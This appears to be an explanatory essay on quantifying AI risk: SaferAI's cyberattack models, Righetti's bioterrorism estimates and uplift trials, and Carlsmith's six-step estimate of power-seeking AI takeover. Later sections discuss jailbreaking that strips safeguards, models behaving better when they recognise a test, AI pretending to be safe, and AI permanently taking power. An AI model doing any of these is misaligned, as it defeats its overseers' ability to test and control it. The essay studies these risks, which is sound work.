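The modellers next need a measure of what an AI model can do, which they call a key risk indicator. They chose two benchmarks from about two dozen. Cybench contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Both were hard enough at the time to leave room for improvement, and the modellers could rank the tasks in each by difficulty.

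Experts then estimate each factor for AI models that can solve harder and harder tasks, as they did for a single step in the malware study described earlier. Their estimates give analysts a scale that converts a test score into a probability, a number of attackers or an amount of damage. Analysts can use this scale for later models without asking the experts again.

SaferAI asked human experts about only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. It approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part in a study using the IDEA protocol. Each expert had to provide up to 50 sets of estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. The process takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated experts by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as one of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists.

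The estimates also assume that attackers have full access to the AI model and that no safeguard stops them. Murray and colleagues justify this by noting that people can still get around frontier models' safeguards. Once safeguards improve, they suggest, modelers should also multiply by the chance that an attacker gets access. In the invented example, if safeguards stopped half of the groups from using AI and those groups carried on as before without it, the expected loss would fall from $14.9 million to about $9.4 million.

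Scores on the two benchmarks have risen quickly. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half later that year. BountyBench was harder, and the best score SaferAI used was 12.5%. The study therefore made one set of estimates for the best AI of late 2025 and another for a hypothetical model that had "saturated" both tests by reliably solving their hardest tasks. AI has improved a great deal since then, and Jackson and colleagues describe saturation as a growing problem for benchmarks in general. The estimates for saturated tests are probably more relevant now, at least for the parts of the model that depend on Cybench. But once an AI saturates the tests, the method gives the same estimate for any more capable successor, so the experts would have to make new estimates using harder tests.

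### Combining the estimates

Finally, SaferAI combines the factors by Monte Carlo simulation, the method EPA uses in its second tier. Each run draws a random value for every factor and multiplies the values to give a possible annual loss.

The analysts first turn each expert's low, high and best guesses into a probability curve. For quantities such as damage, they use a curve whose mean is (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6. If the curve runs from $200,000 to $5 million and peaks at $500,000, the mean is $1.2 million. That is more than twice the most likely value, because the curve extends much further above that value than below it. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would therefore underestimate the expected loss.

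The result also depends on whether the errors in different factors are related. Suppose the true value of each factor in the $4 million example has a 90% chance of being between one third and three times the figure given. The next table treats $4 million as the median and assumes that each figure is as likely to be too high by a given ratio as too low by the same ratio.

| Errors in the four factors | 90% range for the annual loss | Mean |
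|---|---|---|
| Independent | $0.4 million to $36 million | $10 million |
| All in the same direction and equally large | $0.05 million to $324 million | $140 million |

Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together, as in a Stage 2 estimate, also gives the range in the bottom row. A simulation with independent errors gives a much narrower range because a high value for one factor is often offset by a low value for another. Both rows use the same evidence, so the formal model's apparent extra precision comes from assuming independence.

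Someone who underestimates how useful AI is to attackers is likely to do so for every factor, so errors across factors probably aren't independent. SaferAI partly addresses this by taking all the values in a run from the same expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes nothing and another thinks it doubles all four factors. If each run uses one expert, the estimated loss either stays the same or becomes 16 times as high, for an average of 8.5 times the original. Mixing their answers at random would give an average of only about 5 times the original.

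Some links between the factors are still missing. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher success rate would probably attract more attackers, but they model the two separately. Adding every link would be a lot of work, because a model with ten factors has 45 pairs.

### When steps depend on one another

The steps in a single attack can also be correlated. If an attack has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the steps are fully correlated, so that anyone who succeeds at one succeeds at all of them, the attack succeeds 80% of the time.

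Real attacks probably fall somewhere in between, and a Bayesian network can represent why. This kind of network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' states.

Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and have a 95% chance of succeeding at each step, while the other half have a 65% chance. The average success rate at the first step is still 80%. But the skilled half complete all five steps 77% of the time and the unskilled half 12% of the time, so 44% of attacks succeed overall. In the network, skill is one node with arrows to all five steps.

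Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from effects. An attacker they know nothing about has a 50% chance of being skilled. That chance rises to 59% after the attacker completes one step and to 82% after four. The average chance of completing the next step therefore rises from 80% for the first step to 90% for the fifth.

SaferAI's networks have no node for skill. Murray and colleagues instead ask experts to estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded, as in a Stage 2 estimate. An expert who forgot that assumption and answered 80% for every step would put the total at 33% instead of 44%. Benchmark scores are also nodes, with arrows to the steps and quantities that depend on them, so a better score changes the estimates for several parts of the attack at once.

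### What the nine models found

With the AI of late 2025, the estimated annual loss was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios.

| Attack | Attackers | Estimated loss with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and business email fraud | OC1 | Higher (largest relative increase) |
| Data theft and extortion | OC2 | Higher |
| Stealing and selling access to networks | OC2 | Higher |
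| Denial of service | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, small companies | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, large companies | OC3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure facilities | OC4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure facilities | OC4 | Higher |
| Espionage | OC5 | Lower |

The seven-out-of-nine result is less informative than it looks, because SaferAI had chosen scenarios where it expected AI to help. The largest increase is also in the phishing scenario, which the benchmarks fit worst because neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. This is plausible, but their estimate depends little on the test scores.

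The estimated losses rose considerably further for saturated benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. In the models, AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse. SaferAI included small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger victims. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed signs for infrastructure.

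The two decreases are surprising, since attackers who find AI unhelpful can stop using it. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The simulated experts thought the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the damage example above, keeping the most likely value at $500,000 but narrowing the range to $300,000–$800,000 would reduce the mean from $1.2 million to about $520,000. At least part of the apparent benefit to victims therefore comes from how the simulated experts express uncertainty.

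### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI could compare simulated experts with human experts in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower.

These differences multiply. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower, even if both groups agreed on the chance of success. In the actual comparison for this scenario, the increases that the human experts expected could be more than ten times as large as those from the simulated experts.

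Nobody knows whether the human experts' or the simulated experts' estimates are more accurate. The human experts' ranges were wider for more capable AI, which makes sense because nobody had seen such systems in use, while the simulated experts' ranges showed no clear pattern. The simulated experts' estimates of harm were also sometimes lower for a model that could solve a harder task, although SaferAI had specified that the model could solve all the easier ones too. The five simulated experts' estimates agreed more closely than the nine human experts' did, perhaps because the same AI model produced all five sets.

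The human experts also made odd choices, with one giving a figure a third of the baseline and another giving the same answer for every level of AI ability. They disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 100%. Their combined distribution was so lopsided that the mean loss was higher than at least three quarters of the results.

The instructions given to the simulated experts may explain some of their caution. In the prompt published with their method, Murray and colleagues tell the model that it has been overconfident in the past and that AI mistakes make an attack more likely to fail. If SaferAI used similar wording for all nine scenarios, that wording could partly explain the finding that AI slows down skilled attackers. Rerunning the estimates without those lines would be an inexpensive test.

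Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. This is reasonable when an error affects every scenario equally, because the ranking stays the same. But the tendency to give narrow ranges reduced some estimates much more than others, so it could also change the ranking.

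More generally, an expected annual loss gives little information about catastrophes. Murray and colleagues note that damage per attack probably has a "fat tail", in which rare disasters make up much of the total, and that experts find such tails hard to estimate. In the original $4 million example, there are four successful attacks a year. Suppose that one success in 10,000 causes $10 billion in damage. This would double the annual average to $8 million, but ten years of data would have only a 0.4% chance of including such an attack. For decisions about catastrophic risk, analysts would have to model the tail separately and report the probability of exceeding a certain loss.

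### A network for setting thresholds

Jackson and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, but to determine when the risk from an AI model has become high enough to require a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. They say that developers' own capability thresholds are often vague. Amazon, for example, refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker without saying how much uplift is material.

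SaferAI models how particular attackers would carry out a particular kind of attack. Jackson and colleagues instead propose a network that would represent the wider causes of a threat, including how well people defend themselves, and they use phishing as their case study. They don't propose a definitive threshold, but they give an invented example of how one might work.

Suppose a government requires a pause if the chance that phishing losses will double within a year is above 10%. If a model greatly helps attackers, that chance is 60% with weak defences and 15% with strong ones. If the model doesn't help much, the chance is 2% either way.

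| Situation | Chance that the model greatly helps attackers | Chance that defences are strong | Chance that losses double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20% | 50% | 9.1% |
| After a worrying red-team result | 30% | 50% | 12.7% |
| After companies improve their defences | 30% | 80% | 8.6% |

The test result raises the estimated risk above the threshold, and better defences bring it back down without any change to the AI model. A threshold based only on capability would not account for the effect of those defences. Nor would SaferAI's nine risk models, which assume that defences stay the same, although its modellers say they could include changes in defences.

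Arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, so the network can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Analysts can get around this by using separate nodes for each month or year, but then they need many more estimates. The number of probabilities also grows quickly as a node gains causes. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Most of these would have to come from expert judgement.

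In their paper on open problems, Jackson and colleagues, who include SaferAI researchers, expect analysts to need several models because different decisions require different information. A company deciding which step of an attack to block needs a model that breaks the attack into steps, while a regulator with a fixed threshold mainly needs a reliable estimate of the total risk. They also think models can be useful together even when their dollar figures disagree. If two models built on different assumptions both rank one defence above another, that is some reason to trust the ranking, though a weaker one if both relied on the same experts.

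### Would it be better to ask for the total?

A much simpler approach is to give cybersecurity experts a full description of a new AI model and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. Some critics of SaferAI's method expect this to be more accurate. They argue that the largest uncertainties lie outside the individual steps, in how people respond to the new model and its effects. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software. An expert who estimates the total can take all of this into account, including anything the designers of a fixed formula left out.

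Experts can also agree on a narrow question while disagreeing about the overall risk. Suppose two experts agree that AI will raise the success rate in the original example from 2% to 3%. With 50 groups, four attempts each and $1 million per success, the formula gives an annual loss of $6 million. But one expert expects the higher profits to double the number of groups, which would raise the loss to $12 million. The other expects companies to respond with better defences that cut the success rate to 1%, which would reduce the loss to $2 million, a sixth of the first expert's estimate.

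SaferAI's modellers argue that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that people who estimate a total may each imagine a different attack. If an expert says only "$12 million", readers can't tell whether that reflects more attackers, better attacks or greater damage. Estimating each factor separately lets other people find the number they disagree with and helps defenders see which step to concentrate on. Some older research on expert judgement also favours splitting up a question, although it isn't clear that the findings apply to AI risk.

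But experts can misread narrow questions too, as two did in the earlier malware study by Murray and colleagues. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues also concede that splitting a question can make the total less accurate. Experts often know roughly how often something succeeds without knowing every way it can happen, and a list of specific routes will leave some out. Murray and colleagues don't yet know whether the better answers to narrow questions make up for the errors from combining them. They would like to use both approaches and compare the results.

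The critics probably have the better argument if the only aim is to predict total damage, because the reactions of attackers and defenders could easily matter more than a few percentage points at one step. But SaferAI's case is stronger for choosing which part of an attack to defend against, because a total alone can't guide that choice. Researchers could compare the two methods by randomly assigning experts to one or the other and checking their forecasts against the following year's losses. Ordinary cybercrime, at least, is common enough for this to work.

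Asking experts for the total first is also faster. Nine experts could give direct estimates after an afternoon's discussion, while SaferAI's process took far longer to cover one scenario out of 560. Under the stopping rule described earlier, a formal model is worth considering only if those direct estimates are not enough to make the decision.

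## What can be estimated for biological attacks, with only a few past cases?

Unlike cybercrime, biological terrorism has produced very little data, and no terrorist has ever started an epidemic. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) cites a count of nine deaths from bioterrorism between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters of 2001. One database lists 130 attempts by terrorists to obtain biological agents, of which 26 succeeded. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, failed several times with biological agents and turned to nerve gas.

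### What the record can rule out

Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. By the rule of three, 50 years without a deliberate epidemic put that bound at about 6% a year, which is too loose to be very informative. If the true probability were 1% a year, there would still be a 61% chance of 50 years without such an epidemic, compared with 93% if it were 0.15% a year. The record is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower probability as under the higher one.

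Past deaths are an even worse guide to expected deaths. Nine deaths in 50 years is about one every five and a half years, but a single epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would have raised the average to 50,000 a year. The record is more useful for attacks with agents that don't spread from person to person. Righetti calculates that such attacks would have to happen more than ten times a year, and kill over 100 people each time, to cause 1,000 deaths a year.

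Attempts are more common than successes, so counting them should improve estimates, but many never become public. The public record includes about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed believed that more than ten people a year intend to use it, about 30 times the rate of recorded incidents. Terrorism also comes in waves, so an average over several quiet decades may be a poor predictor of the next decade.

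The record is even weaker evidence about attackers who have AI. The absence of epidemics could mean that few people want to start one or that few are able to. Righetti reports that the most common explanation is technical difficulty, which also discourages people from trying. If that is right, the record mainly reflects a barrier that AI might lower. If we count only the roughly four years in which capable chatbots have been widely available, the upper bound rises from 6% to 53%.

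### A forecast with a condition attached

With only a few past cases, researchers can ask experts how the risk would change if AI passed a particular test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory work. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

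| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI developers would have to keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By the experts' estimates, these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk. They are demanding, though, because a single sufficiently capable model with freely downloadable weights would defeat the AI safeguards.

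AI soon met the condition in the second row. Most participants had expected this to happen after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top virologists by April 2025. AI had probably also met another of the study's 13 conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. No published trial has shown AI enabling half of non-experts, or even 10%, to make influenza virus.

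A later survey suggests that the current risk is lower than 1.5%. After o3's result was known, the institute asked a different panel of 77 forecasters about almost the same event in 2028, and their median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline. Parry, Williams and colleagues report this estimate, which covers accidental as well as deliberate releases, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

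The new panel may not have known about o3, or may have been less worried. Or the first panel may have treated the condition as news about AI in general. Someone who expects a milestone in the 2030s and is told to imagine it in early 2026 may also imagine much faster progress in everything else. The first panel's 1.5% would then include the effect of that progress as well as the effect of a model that is good at one test.

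### From a trial result to expected deaths

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, instead builds the estimate from its parts. He considers only "lone wolves" (individuals or groups of up to five) who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. His calculation follows the same general pattern as SaferAI's cyber models, but he starts with everyone who might be able to carry out an attack and then estimates how many would want to.

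He then supposes that, in a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by ten percentage points. He also supposes that AI can help them write a satisfactory attack plan. The table shows his inputs, with arrows where AI changes them.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
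| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable attackers per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

The last row is the product of the four above it. Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his calculation uses it as the share who would succeed. The figures in that row stay the same because he assumes that two effects cancel out: AI helps with planning, but the extra people who get that far are less able than those who could do so without AI.

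Adding up the three groups gives one capable attacker about every 120 years without AI and one every 18 years with it. Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20%, and the deaths from an epidemic at 2.5 million. The annual probability of an epidemic therefore rises from 0.16% to 1.14%, and expected deaths rise from about 4,000 to 28,000 a year.

The trial result accounts for only part of that increase. The next table shows the cumulative effect of Righetti's changes, added one at a time.

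| Change | Annual probability of an epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 4,100 |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% | 11,900 |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.57% | 14,200 |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.69% | 17,200 |
| Graduates and others become twice as willing to try | 1.14% | 28,400 |

The trial would measure only the first of these changes, which accounts for about a third of the added risk. Righetti infers the rest from two reasonable guesses, that AI that helps graduates would also help other people and that more people would try if success became more likely. But a reader who sees only "a ten-point uplift means seven times the risk" would not know how much of that figure depends on these guesses.

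Righetti's own headline figures are lower, at 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it. He calls these expected deaths, but they are the medians of his simulations, and a few very bad outcomes make the means much higher. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), his published ranges imply means of about 8,000 and nearly 60,000. A decision based on expected loss should use the means.

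He also considers AI that can help identify more dangerous viruses. In that scenario, the annual probability rises to 1.3% and the median estimate to 52,000 deaths a year, mostly because each epidemic would be deadlier.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) ask the same kind of question about self-spreading software that destroys data. They could draw on real cases, such as the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017, whereas Righetti had to use data from natural epidemics to estimate deaths from a deliberate one.

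### What the trials have measured

The closest thing to Righetti's imagined trial took place in 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one also had access to AI models from that summer, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks and minimal instructions to complete three core laboratory tasks in reconstructing a virus. Parry and colleagues report that 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

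Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about seven. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these models didn't raise success on these tasks by ten points, but it doesn't rule out a smaller gain that would still matter. In Righetti's model, a seven-point gain among graduates alone would raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.38%.

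An eight-week trial may also be too short. Righetti combined experts' estimates of how long attackers would persist with their estimates of how likely each would be to succeed. About 85% of the graduates' total chance of success came from people who would work for at least six months, although only about one in six of those who start would last that long. A short trial with ordinary volunteers could miss any help that AI gives to this small group. But AI could matter most to people who would otherwise give up after a few months.

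Trials on a computer have given very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study involving SecureBio and Scale AI, people with limited training in biology performed at or above expert level when they had AI. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that in trials Anthropic published in May 2025, people did 2.53 times as well on tasks relevant to acquiring biological weapons when they used Claude Opus 4. This result led Anthropic to activate stricter safeguards. Neither result can be used directly in Righetti's model, because scores on computer tasks don't measure success rates in a laboratory.

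The obvious explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain through repetition. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. This case shows that a determined amateur can succeed, but not how often amateurs do, and it concerns chemistry rather than virology. The Active Site trial is better evidence about the average novice in mid-2025, but AI models have improved considerably since then.

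The 2025 panel expected AI to take years longer than it did to match the virologists on a written test, but the 77 forecasters expected AI to help in the laboratory much more than it did. Their median prediction was a success rate of 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 40% and 30%, while superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%.

When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected a repeat of the trial to find a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. An earlier panel was so wrong about the pace of progress on written tests that repeating the trial with current models would be much more informative than these predictions.

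### Which assumption matters most?

Trials can narrow the estimate of laboratory success, but other inputs are more uncertain. For each input, the table shows the ratio of the top to the bottom of Righetti's 90% range without AI.

| Assumption | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 | 4 |
| Laboratory success | 10 | 40 |
| Overcoming practical obstacles | 2.5 | 7 |
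| Willingness to try | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 4 | 4 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100 | 100 |

Willingness to try has the largest effect on the probability of an epidemic. If the inputs are independent and roughly lognormal, it accounts for about 60% of the uncertainty for PhDs and 50% for graduates. For expected deaths, the size of the outbreak matters just as much.

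The reference class problem is also worst for willingness. Past cases of biological terrorism suggest that about 0.01 graduates per million would try in a given year. Attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest about 0.1 per million, if epidemic terrorism is as common as those attempts. In the 2025 survey, answers for graduates ranged from below 0.01 to 100 per million, and Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question. He settled on 0.03 per million. Government agencies could perhaps make better estimates because they know about plots that never became public.

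If willingness were ten times higher or lower in every group than he assumed, AI would still multiply the risk by seven, but the amount of risk it adds would change a great deal.

| Willingness to try | Without AI | With AI | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of Righetti's figures | 0.016% | 0.11% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Righetti's figures | 0.16% | 1.14% | 1 percentage point |
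| Ten times Righetti's figures | 1.6% | 11.4% | 10 percentage points |

An uplift trial can estimate a multiplier for one part of the model well. But whether to release an AI system depends on the added risk, which depends partly on how many people want to start an epidemic, and no laboratory trial can measure that.

Changes to the inputs also compound. In Righetti's simulations, raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% keeps the estimate below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their willingness to one per million keeps it below 33,000. Making both changes pushes it above 100,000. If AI makes success more likely and publicity about AI makes the idea of an attack more popular, assessing each change alone will greatly underestimate the risk.

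### Model or forecast?

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1% a year to 0.6% with AI, not far from his 0.15% and 1%. They had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered, so their agreement supports his estimates less than independent estimates would. Some reviewers gave ranges for the same input that didn't overlap.

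The model's results can also be compared with the institute's conditional forecast. If half of all graduates could make the virus and nothing else changed, Righetti's inputs would put the annual probability at 1.7%, an increase of 1.5 percentage points. The 2025 panel's estimate rose by just under one percentage point if half of non-experts could make it. The two increases are surprisingly close, given that the panel used a higher death threshold and didn't limit the question to lone wolves. But they aren't independent, because Righetti used the panel's answers to help set several of his inputs.

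The model's estimate of the total risk isn't clearly better than one experts give directly. Its largest uncertainties also come from expert judgement, and it leaves out states, larger groups and accidents. It is more useful when new evidence arrives. After the Active Site trial, forecasters lowered their estimates by an amount that nobody can fully explain, whereas someone using the model can change one input and see the effect. As with cyberattacks, the model can also help people choose defences. For example, better screening of DNA orders would reduce the share of attackers who get past the practical obstacles, and halving that share would halve the risk in every group.

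Many decisions don't need that detail. Even if willingness were a tenth of Righetti's figures, AI that reached his thresholds would add about 2,400 expected deaths a year. If a developer could prevent most of them with inexpensive safeguards that rarely interfere with legitimate research, it could adopt those safeguards without knowing whether the true figure is 2,400 or 240,000. The size of the figure matters more for measures with larger downsides, such as withholding a model that would also help scientists develop vaccines. For those decisions, a better count of attempted attacks would probably help more than a more elaborate risk model.

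## What can be estimated for loss of control, with no past cases?

The misuse models multiply the number of attackers by how often they try and how often they succeed, first without AI and then with it. This method doesn't carry over to loss of control. Without an AI system there is nothing to lose control of, so the baseline risk is zero and there is no uplift to measure. There are also no attackers to count. Analysts could count AI systems instead, but a thousand copies of one model may all make the same choice, so they can't be treated as a thousand independent attackers.

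Tests are also harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real use. Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model would act against its developer. Suppose also that such a model would pass a behaviour test 90% of the time, because it can tell what the testers want to see, and that a harmless model would pass 98% of the time. A pass then lowers the estimated chance only from 10% to 9.3%.

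In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered applying SaferAI's cyberattack method to loss of control and concluded that every stage breaks down. Loss of control has no catalogue of steps like MITRE ATT&CK and no past catastrophes, and tests of a model's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do) are too immature to supply the inputs.

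### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) is the best-known attempt to quantify the risk despite the lack of past cases. It estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joe Carlsmith first made the report public in 2021, when he was a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy.

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

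Carlsmith splits the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The forecaster Eli Lifland gives his own figures for the same steps in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and Nate Soares does so in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI takeover.

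| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
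| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 30% | 69% |

Carlsmith's lowest figures are for steps 3 and 5. At step 3, he thinks developers may find ways to train most power-seeking out of their systems, and that ordinary tests should expose many of the problems that remain. A system could pretend to be safe, but he regards this as fairly specific behaviour that people will look for. At step 5, he points out that $1 trillion is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina and far short of the loss of all human power, so people would have a chance to respond in between. If we compare logarithms, as SaferAI did for cyberattacks, these two steps account for about three quarters of the gap between Carlsmith's and Lifland's estimates, and about two thirds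 of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's.

Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't follow all six steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps.

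The first two steps look much more likely now than they did in 2021, since AI agents already plan, write software and hack. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would raise the product from 5% to 10%. But the other figures probably need to change too. Carlsmith's 40% for step 3 partly reflects the 50 years he thought people might have to solve the problem, and they may have much less.

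His estimate also covers every AI system built before 2070, so it can't be used directly in a decision about one model. If the 5% were spread evenly over 500 frontier releases, each would carry a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the break-even point in the release example. But nobody knows how to divide the risk among models, and it is presumably concentrated in the most capable ones.

### Does splitting the question lower the answer?

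Soares thinks Carlsmith's format pushes the estimate down. People like to appear reasonably uncertain, so they tend to choose probabilities near 50% for each step. With n steps, this drives the product towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six, whatever the subject. Even assigning 90% to each of six steps gives a product of only about 53%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

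One cause is correlation between the steps, as in the cyberattack models. Whatever went wrong by step 4 probably makes step 5 more likely, so the later probabilities should be very high, and most people are reluctant to write down 98%. This seems to have affected Soares, who got 77% when he split the question into three steps and 69% when he split it into six.

Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection and included a three-step version of his argument, which also gives about 5%. This is a weak check, because he chose the figures to be consistent with the longer version. His better reply is that some claims do require several separate things to be true. The chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack is tiny, and anyone estimating it should multiply the probabilities. In his view, a catastrophe likewise requires that AI arrives, that making it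 safe is hard, and that people fail to contain it. Someone can be unsure about each of these for different reasons.

The table partly supports Carlsmith, because three people used the same six steps and got answers from 5% to 69%. Someone who already expects a catastrophe can still reach a high estimate with this format. But the format could lower the estimates of people who have no firm view, who most need a method.

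Lifland makes the related objection that the steps encourage readers to think about one AI system, or one group of them, when the world has to stay safe from all of them. If 20 developers each independently had a 5% chance of releasing a system that takes over, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64%. Lifland would rather ask how likely the world is to reach a stable state in which nobody releases such a system. Carlsmith agrees that this matters, but he thinks a full account of good outcomes would involve many other subjects, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

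Soares suggests a similar exercise of listing what has to go right. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that this figure depends almost entirely on the claim that humanity needs all three, since people might survive with less time or solve an easy problem with mediocre research. His own list also depends on whether every step is necessary, though he is more confident that most catastrophes would require his steps.

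### Do the steps assume the danger?

Other critics think the steps make the answer too high. Readers reach step 5 after spending four steps picturing AI systems that seek power, and a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. Carlsmith shares some of this worry. To him, the whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that forecasts of this type are usually wrong in ways that nobody discussed. He also says that most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

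The argument assumes that systems with very different goals would all find power useful and therefore seek it. Some researchers have tried to prove versions of this mathematically. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such proofs and applies them to two prominent examples. If power-seeking is rare, even among badly trained systems, most of the later steps in the argument apply to few systems.

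Using these steps doesn't commit anyone to a high estimate. A sceptic who puts step 3 at 2% instead of 40%, and accepts everything else, gets a total of about 0.26%. But the format settles little, because changing this one judgement lowers the total twentyfold, and there are no past cases that could show whether 2% or 40% is closer.

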